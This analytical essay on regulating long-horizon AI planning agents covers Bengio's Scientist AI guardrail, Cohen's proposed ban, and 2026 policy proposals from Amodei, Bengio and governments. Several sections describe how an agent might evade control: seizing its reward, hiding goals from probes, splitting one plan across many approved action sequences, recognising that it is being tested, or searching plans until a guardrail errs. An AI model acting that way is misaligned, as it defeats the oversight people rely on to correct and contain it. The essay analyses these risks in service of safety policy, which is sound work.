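Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. The system gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and to simpler ones. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory that is 10 bits longer starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. Bengio and colleagues think this makes hidden agendas unlikely, since a theory with an agenda written into it would be longer than the same theory without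 one.

The system also averages over theories instead of choosing one. Suppose two theories about a new chemical fit the data equally well, but one puts the chance that heating it causes an explosion at 90% and the other puts it at zero. An ordinary neural network might settle on either theory. Scientist AI should answer 45%, which is high enough to justify not heating the chemical.

Most training data is text written by people, some of whom were lying or mistaken. A language model learns to continue such text. Scientist AI would instead record that somebody wrote a sentence and look for possible explanations, including that the sentence is true. People could then ask for the probability that a claim is true as well as the probability that somebody would make it. Bengio summarizes the approach as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety" in the transcript published by 80,000 Hours.

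### Why prediction could still influence the world

A predictor can acquire an incentive to change the world if its developers reward it carelessly. For example, developers might reward a system for accurately forecasting bank failures. If it publicly predicts that a healthy bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Over time, training might favour forecasts that cause failures.

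In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to rule this out by training the predictor on a fixed set of data. Developers may not use the consequences of its published predictions to reward it or to choose between versions of it. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations. The predictor can still forecast the effect of publishing a forecast, but nothing in its training favours one effect over another.

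As further protection, the 2025 design starts the system afresh with each question, without memories that could help it pursue a plan. Users can also ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that it doesn't have to account for the answer's influence.

### Using the predictor as a guardrail

The predictor's first intended use is to check other agents' actions. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation of the rule, and block the action if that probability is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and argues that the predictor should supplement independent checks and operational controls rather than replace them.

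The 2026 design compares the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds it. It measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of harm to the chance of no harm. An answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the log-odds by about 0.69, so the guardrail would withhold it if the limit for each answer were 0.1.

However, 50 answers that each added just under 0.1 would all pass. If the increases added up, the risk would rise from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest a total budget for risk, but they leave the details to future work. The problem resembles the one with Osogami's rule, where steps that look safe separately can be dangerous together.

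### A theorem and its assumptions

The 2026 paper also considers whether training could accidentally produce a dangerous predictor, one that underestimates harm in exactly the cases where its mistakes would allow a disaster.

The proof groups all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

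This follows easily from the definitions. The difficult part is showing that *R* and *C* are small. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because a disaster requires many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a disaster happens only if the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot approves 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

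The paper presents that number only as an illustration and does not assume that the mistakes are independent. If one predictor in a million had a hidden goal that produced all 10,000 mistakes, the share would be one in a million. *C* would also matter more in that case, because training might happen to favour whatever produces the hidden goal. The reply is that training does not directly reward a predictor for causing harm. This is plausible, but nobody can yet calculate *R* or *C* for a real system. Experiments could show that *R* is too large, but could not prove on their own that it is small.

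### Progress by 2026

The published case for Scientist AI was still mostly theoretical in mid-2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify what the process for separating facts from people's claims must achieve, but do not give a finished algorithm. They leave experimental tests of several central assumptions to future work.

Bengio launched LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test core components at scale.

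LawZero plans to adapt existing language models as guardrails in the short term and train a predictor from scratch in the longer term. The first approach should be quicker but would keep some of the habits those models learned from people. According to a summary of Bengio's April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, a version of the predictor that could match the leading models would cost billions of dollars.

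Wiblin also suggested that companies would already be investing heavily in the method if it really produced more capable AI. Bengio answered that they did not understand it yet, partly because he had not published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Critics of the project think it may arrive too late to matter. That objection is strong if companies will soon build agents that can escape control, but a ban on long-term planning agents would make it much weaker by delaying them.

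### Turning the predictor into an agent

A good predictor is most of what someone needs to build an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI, like any other predictor, into an agent by running it in a loop.

Bengio now wants to build a safe version of this. He told Wiblin that an honest predictor could estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and that asking it such questions about possible actions is enough to produce an agent.

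The risk depends on how the program uses the answers. Suppose plan A has a 95% chance of achieving the goal and a 90% chance of being safe, while plan B's chances are 80% and 99.9%. If success and safety are independent, the chance of achieving both is 85.5% for A and 79.9% for B. A program that maximized this combined probability would choose A and accept a 10% chance of harm. A guardrail that rejected any plan with more than a 1% chance of harm would leave only B.

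Searching through plans also makes the predictor's mistakes matter more. If it wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000, a program that submits 1,000 dangerous plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The 2025 paper similarly warns that a capable system could find a strange interpretation that satisfies both a difficult goal and the safety rule.

Still, an agent built this way might avoid the mistake that Cohen fears. Scientist AI is supposed to distinguish a fact from a report of that fact. In his thought experiment about the box and the camera, a program could therefore query the predictor about whether the world will really improve, not whether the camera will show a higher number, and covering the lens would achieve nothing. This requires the predictor to give the words their intended meaning, and the 2026 paper, by its own account, only partly solves the problem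 of extracting what a model has learned. Power and self-preservation could also still be useful to an agent with the right goal.

None of this restrains someone who builds the agent without a guardrail. Bengio told Wiblin that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to "fend for yourself". A legal exemption for such predictors would therefore need the same safeguards as one for imitators.

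### Would they stop an agent from seizing its reward?

If a company planned to train a long-horizon reinforcement learner that might be able to escape human control, the measures would apply at different times.

| Measure | When it could first stop the agent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 prohibition | Before training | Regulators finding out about the training run |
| Limit on actions | Before deployment | People recognizing a dangerous plan from its early steps |
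| Ceiling on agency | Once there is a network to measure | Accurate probes, even in a model that hides its goals |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | When the agent proposes an action | A predictor that is capable enough and that nobody can bypass |

Osogami suggests writing the limit on actions into the agent's objective, so that it either finishes its task in time or shuts down. This could reduce its incentive to seize control. In the earlier example, where seizing control was worthwhile only beyond 380 steps, an agent limited to 100 actions would comply, because it would earn 90 by complying and 76 by trying to seize control. But if it could prepare during obedient work, the attempt would earn it 94.

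The incentive also returns if training produces an agent that pursues rewards that come after its limit. Such an agent could spread one plan over hundreds of approved sequences. Separate software that keeps the count would still interrupt the agent, giving people regular chances to notice the plan, but without changing the agent's goals.

A ceiling on agency might rule out an agent that seeks reward in every task, because that is a very rigid preference. But the probes might learn to recognize stubbornness in ordinary work instead. They could then miss an agent that is waiting for a chance to pursue one fixed goal, since it could be flexible about everything else, ask permission often, and drop any task on request.

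The guardrail has a clear advantage because a predictor without goals would have no use for the kind of bribe that Cohen thought could win over other AI guards. But Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and that more research is needed to know whether it would guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

Only the prohibition would prevent the agent from existing, so it offers the best protection against this danger if governments can enforce it. The other measures are more useful for agents the ban would not cover, including those that could cause serious damage but not escape permanently. A limit on actions is probably the easiest to introduce, since companies can already log what their agents do. The guardrail could eventually be most useful for giving regulators a reason to allow some long-term planners, if it reliably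 stopped agents that researchers had trained to get past it.

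## Costs, competition and political support

The economic cost of adopting a prohibition rose between 2024 and 2026. Cohen and his co-authors did not consider the systems of 2024 dangerous enough to ban, so their rule would not have taken any product off the market. Leading companies have since begun to sell agents that work on a task for hours or days, and investors are investing in the hope of agents that can do much more.

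### What a ban would cost now

Customers value an agent that finishes a long job alone more than one that needs new instructions every few minutes. Developers can improve this ability by rewarding agents for results that arrive late in a task. Cohen wants to stop this kind of training above a certain level of capability, so a company that complied would have to give up the improvement its customers most want.

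*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic had just made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion. This is the revenue available if a company won every possible customer, so the figure is a sales pitch. If it is annual, it equals about a quarter of world output. Anthropic then went public in November at $83 a share, a debut The Straits Times described as record-breaking in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). These figures cover the whole company and do not show how much of its value comes from agents.

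The cost of a ban also depends on where regulators set the capability limit. A limit just above the level of today's agents would leave existing tools in use but block the successors investors were counting on. A lower limit would force businesses to stop using agents they already rely on, including some harmless ones.

Some people would die because the restrictions delayed cures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

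About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ban that delayed it by one year would lead to roughly six million preventable deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the ban would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Someone who accepts Cohen's argument would probably expect a much larger reduction, while someone who rejects it might expect none. The delay might also be shorter than a year, because the ban would still allow systems that only make predictions, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

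Legislators have sometimes set a limit before it would disrupt existing work. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Lord Hunt of Kings Heath recalled that Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment had proposed a 14-day limit on human embryo experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. No laboratory had to abandon its work, and Hunt thought the early rule later helped British research. A ban on dangerous long-term planners would similarly have caused little disruption in 2024.

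### Acting before the boundary is clear

Cohen responds to the objection about cost by arguing that it is too dangerous to wait for a precise boundary between safe and dangerous planners. Governments can relax a ban that turns out to be too broad, but it may be impossible to recall a planner that has escaped. He did not mention that waiting also makes a ban politically harder, since every year of sales gives more companies and customers a reason to oppose it.

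The smaller first steps he suggested, export controls and more openness about safety tests, would cost much less but also achieve much less, because an American company could comply with both and still build the planner. Export controls would only make it harder for others to follow. With more openness, officials would at least learn about failed tests. Some of this openness has come about without a law. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

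Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that academics had two socially acceptable ways to avoid his argument. They could say that they did not speculate, or that some other problem worried them more, without explaining why his did not. He thought the vast majority of academic responses, other than agreement, were one of these two. That is unfair to critics such as Turner, whose objection about what training produces addresses the argument directly.

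California's SB 1047 would have exposed AI developers to penalties if their models caused catastrophes, such as cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Cohen argued that the firm stood to lose a lot from the bill only if products from the companies it funded might really do such harm, even though the bill's opponents publicly called the risks speculative. But a company can fear lawsuits and legal fees without expecting a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A ban on long-horizon planners would be far stricter and would probably meet stronger opposition.

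### Why companies race

A company that decides not to train a long-horizon planner may lose its customers to one that does. Suppose two companies are each considering whether to train a planner that might escape control. If neither does, each company is worth 100. If only one does, it is worth 150 and its rival 40. If both do, each is worth 100. But every planner has some chance of causing a disaster that leaves both worth nothing.

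| Chance of disaster per planner | Rival holds back: build or hold back | Rival builds: build or hold back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135 or 100 | 81 or 36 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 40% | 90 or 100 | 36 or 24 | Do what the rival does |
| 70% | 45 or 100 | 9 or 12 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

In the 10% row, both companies build and get 81 each, instead of the 100 each they would have had if both had held back. Each would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, so a promise would not help, but a law would if it reduced the value of building by more than 45. At 40%, each company would hold back if it could be sure that the other would, so reliable inspections might be enough. The 70% row resembles Cohen's button on Mars, which nobody would race to press if everyone understood what it did.

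The companies may also disagree about the danger. If one puts the risk at 10% and another puts it at 40%, the less worried company will build regardless, and the more worried one will then build too. The least worried company can therefore lead all the others to build.

These numbers cover only the effects on the companies. If two planners each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%, and the public would bear most of that risk. A government may therefore have good reason to forbid a planner even when building it is a reasonable risk for the developer.

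Bengio rejects the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026), he called the race "the product of choices" made by the companies. He said they could slow down, but that nobody should count on them to do so.

Anthropic has since shown that one company can slow down a little. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the delay, so investors did not obviously mind, though share prices move for many reasons. But a six-week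 delay is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up long-term planners altogether.

### Rival countries

The race between countries is harder to stop because no legislature governs them all. In the Lords debate, Hunt asked the British government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Lord Markham replied that even nuclear weapons, which require huge, visible facilities, had spread to North Korea. He thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide. He feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would get it first if the West restricted itself.

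Markham probably overstates how easy it would be to train a leading model in secret, since training one from scratch takes a large data centre. A hostile group could more easily modify a published model.

He also assumes that whoever builds the system first will control it. If Cohen is right about planners, that is wrong, and a British planner that escaped would be as dangerous as a North Korean one. A government that shared this view would still want to stop other countries from building a planner, but it would gain nothing by building one first. Markham hoped that researchers could develop a kill switch and share it with everyone, but the kind of planner Cohen describes would try to prevent people from using it.

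Hunt pointed out that governments had signed a major nuclear arms treaty during the Cold War, and that more than 98% of countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Other peers doubted that a moratorium was practical. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce one. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but unachievable in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI development while Donald Trump was president.

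That is a serious obstacle for Scher and colleagues' plan, which requires the United States to lead a coalition with China. A country can adopt a ban alone, but its companies will complain, correctly, that foreign rivals are free to continue.

### The case for resilience

Some researchers think this debate puts too much weight on what AI systems can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe AI as transformative but expect people and organizations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves. They think how fast society changes will depend more on the speed of that adaptation than on AI's capabilities.

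Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. Someone who wants to protect existing institutions might be content with that delay. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe, for instance by doing some of the testing on computers. They want institutions to remain a source of stability, which they think will require serious reform.

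They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a strategy that depends on keeping such models from existing or spreading will have gaps, and society will need other defences. They call resilience the most neglected of these. For example, a power company might keep manual controls so that its staff could restore electricity after an AI agent broke into its computers.

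Kapoor and colleagues criticize many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics for assuming that capabilities decide everything. They say that critics who share this assumption rely mainly on slowing capabilities down. This partly describes the 2024 proposal, although Cohen and his co-authors accepted that a ban would need other institutions alongside it.

Resilience only partly answers Cohen's concern, because it helps people recover from a disaster and he fears an agent that would prevent any recovery. But better defences could also make it harder for an agent to escape, so regulators could allow more planning agents without taking more risk. Resilience and a ban are therefore compatible, and spending on resilience could reduce the cost of a ban.

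Kapoor and colleagues also have evidence about how soon such a ban would be needed. They had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. This gap is mildly reassuring, because taking control from people would be a very open-ended task. But the results are weak evidence about later models, and an agent might be able to break into computers long before it could write a good paper.

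### Bengio's proposal to the Security Council

Bengio co-wrote the 2024 article, but his speech to the Security Council two and a half years later did not mention long-term planning. He said that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy. He also called for compulsory liability insurance, reports of all security incidents, and licences like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

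This is broader than the 2024 prohibition. Bengio named three threats: misuse by people such as terrorists, concentration of power, and loss of control. A ban on long-horizon planning agents mainly addresses loss of control, because a system that only makes predictions could still help a terrorist make a weapon.

Prohibition and licensing might have the same result for a dangerously capable planning agent. Cohen thinks nobody can currently show that such an agent would be safe, so honest experts who agreed with him would refuse every licence application. Experts who trusted safety tests more than he does might grant some. Under licensing, a panel of experts would therefore make the decision that a prohibition would write into law. The advantage of licensing is that the panel could approve a safe design as soon as somebody had one, without waiting for a legislature to lift a ban.

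Insurance would give developers a financial reason to be cautious, at least about disasters after which claims could still be paid. If an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, an insurer would charge more than $100 million a year, and the developer could lower the premium by making the agent safer. The premium would not reflect the risk of a permanent takeover, the danger that most concerns Cohen, because no insurer could pay for it and nobody would be in a position to claim.

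### Amodei's plan

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build AI safely.

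Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter article, summarizes the five rules he wants in law for companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- Government testers or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
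- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first.
- Regulators would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching gains in safety and security.

The power to block training is new. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked only that the government be able to block or deter the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and warned against heavy-handed regulation. Cohen had similarly shifted from deployment to development between 2022 and 2024.

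| | 2024 prohibition | Bengio's proposal | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Dangerously capable long-term planners | Any system that could cause large-scale harm | Models from companies at or near the frontier |
| May a developer start training? | No | Only after showing that training is safe | Yes, unless regulators block it |
| What would allow a dangerously capable planner | A change in the law, once people can verify safety | Approval by independent experts | Enough progress on safety to satisfy regulators |

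Amodei's plan might not stop a long-term planner. The waiting period restricts what a new model may work on for a few months, but not how far ahead it plans. The decision to block training would depend partly on tests, and a capable planner might recognize that it was being tested. The embedded evaluators could be more useful to supporters of a ban, because they could see during training what a company was rewarding its agents for, and over what period.

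David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance but small ones cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to spend twice its revenue.

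The argument is strong against a rule that covers every developer but weaker against Amodei's plan, which exempts companies far from the frontier. Even under that plan, the argument still applies to a start-up that is catching up. The exemption creates a different problem, because safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and modify.

Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. The 2024 prohibition is less open to the charge than his plan, because no company could get around a ban by spending more on lawyers. The ban could still protect market leaders from a newcomer that hoped to overtake them with a better planner.

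Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he does not think the head of the company winning the race should decide its pace.

Other critics consider the plan much too weak. While he waits for a law, Amodei has committed Anthropic to a delay of only 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that the company is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI, in which case the delays would postpone that point by a total of 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

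The longer wait Amodei wants for everyone would total 12 to 18 months over six generations. According to Parekh, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, the law could erase that lead unless China adopted something similar. The real loss would be smaller, because a company could continue other research during each wait. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and to keep its export controls.

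### What governments have done

No government appears to have adopted a rule aimed at long-horizon planning. The EU's AI Act binds developers, but its threshold for the largest models depends on training compute, not on how far ahead a system plans.

In Britain, the minister who answered Hunt in January 2026 defended the policy of regulating most AI systems at the point of use, through existing regulators. She said the government was prepared to go further but announced no bill. Another speaker in the debate objected that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. By late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the call, according to VandeHei and Allen.

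American officials had expected a law much earlier. In March, Sacks said that Congress could pass bipartisan AI legislation within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). The summer's incidents and Amodei's first essay made the warnings more urgent. Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Amodei said in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

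The administration dismissed such warnings. Trump called them "hoaxes", according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), and Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic". On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. They also reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

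Europe and Canada were more receptive. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that she would invite the largest AI companies to talks about slowing frontier AI development. Canada and Germany together gave LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million), more than five times what donors had given it at its launch. The money was for developing a possible alternative to dangerous agents and did not come with a ban on building them.

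*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though Trump could veto it. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas, so a state could in principle try a ban on long-term planners first, but developers there could move to another state. Neither Bengio's speech nor Parekh's summary of Amodei's plan gives legislators a reason to ask how far ahead an agent plans.
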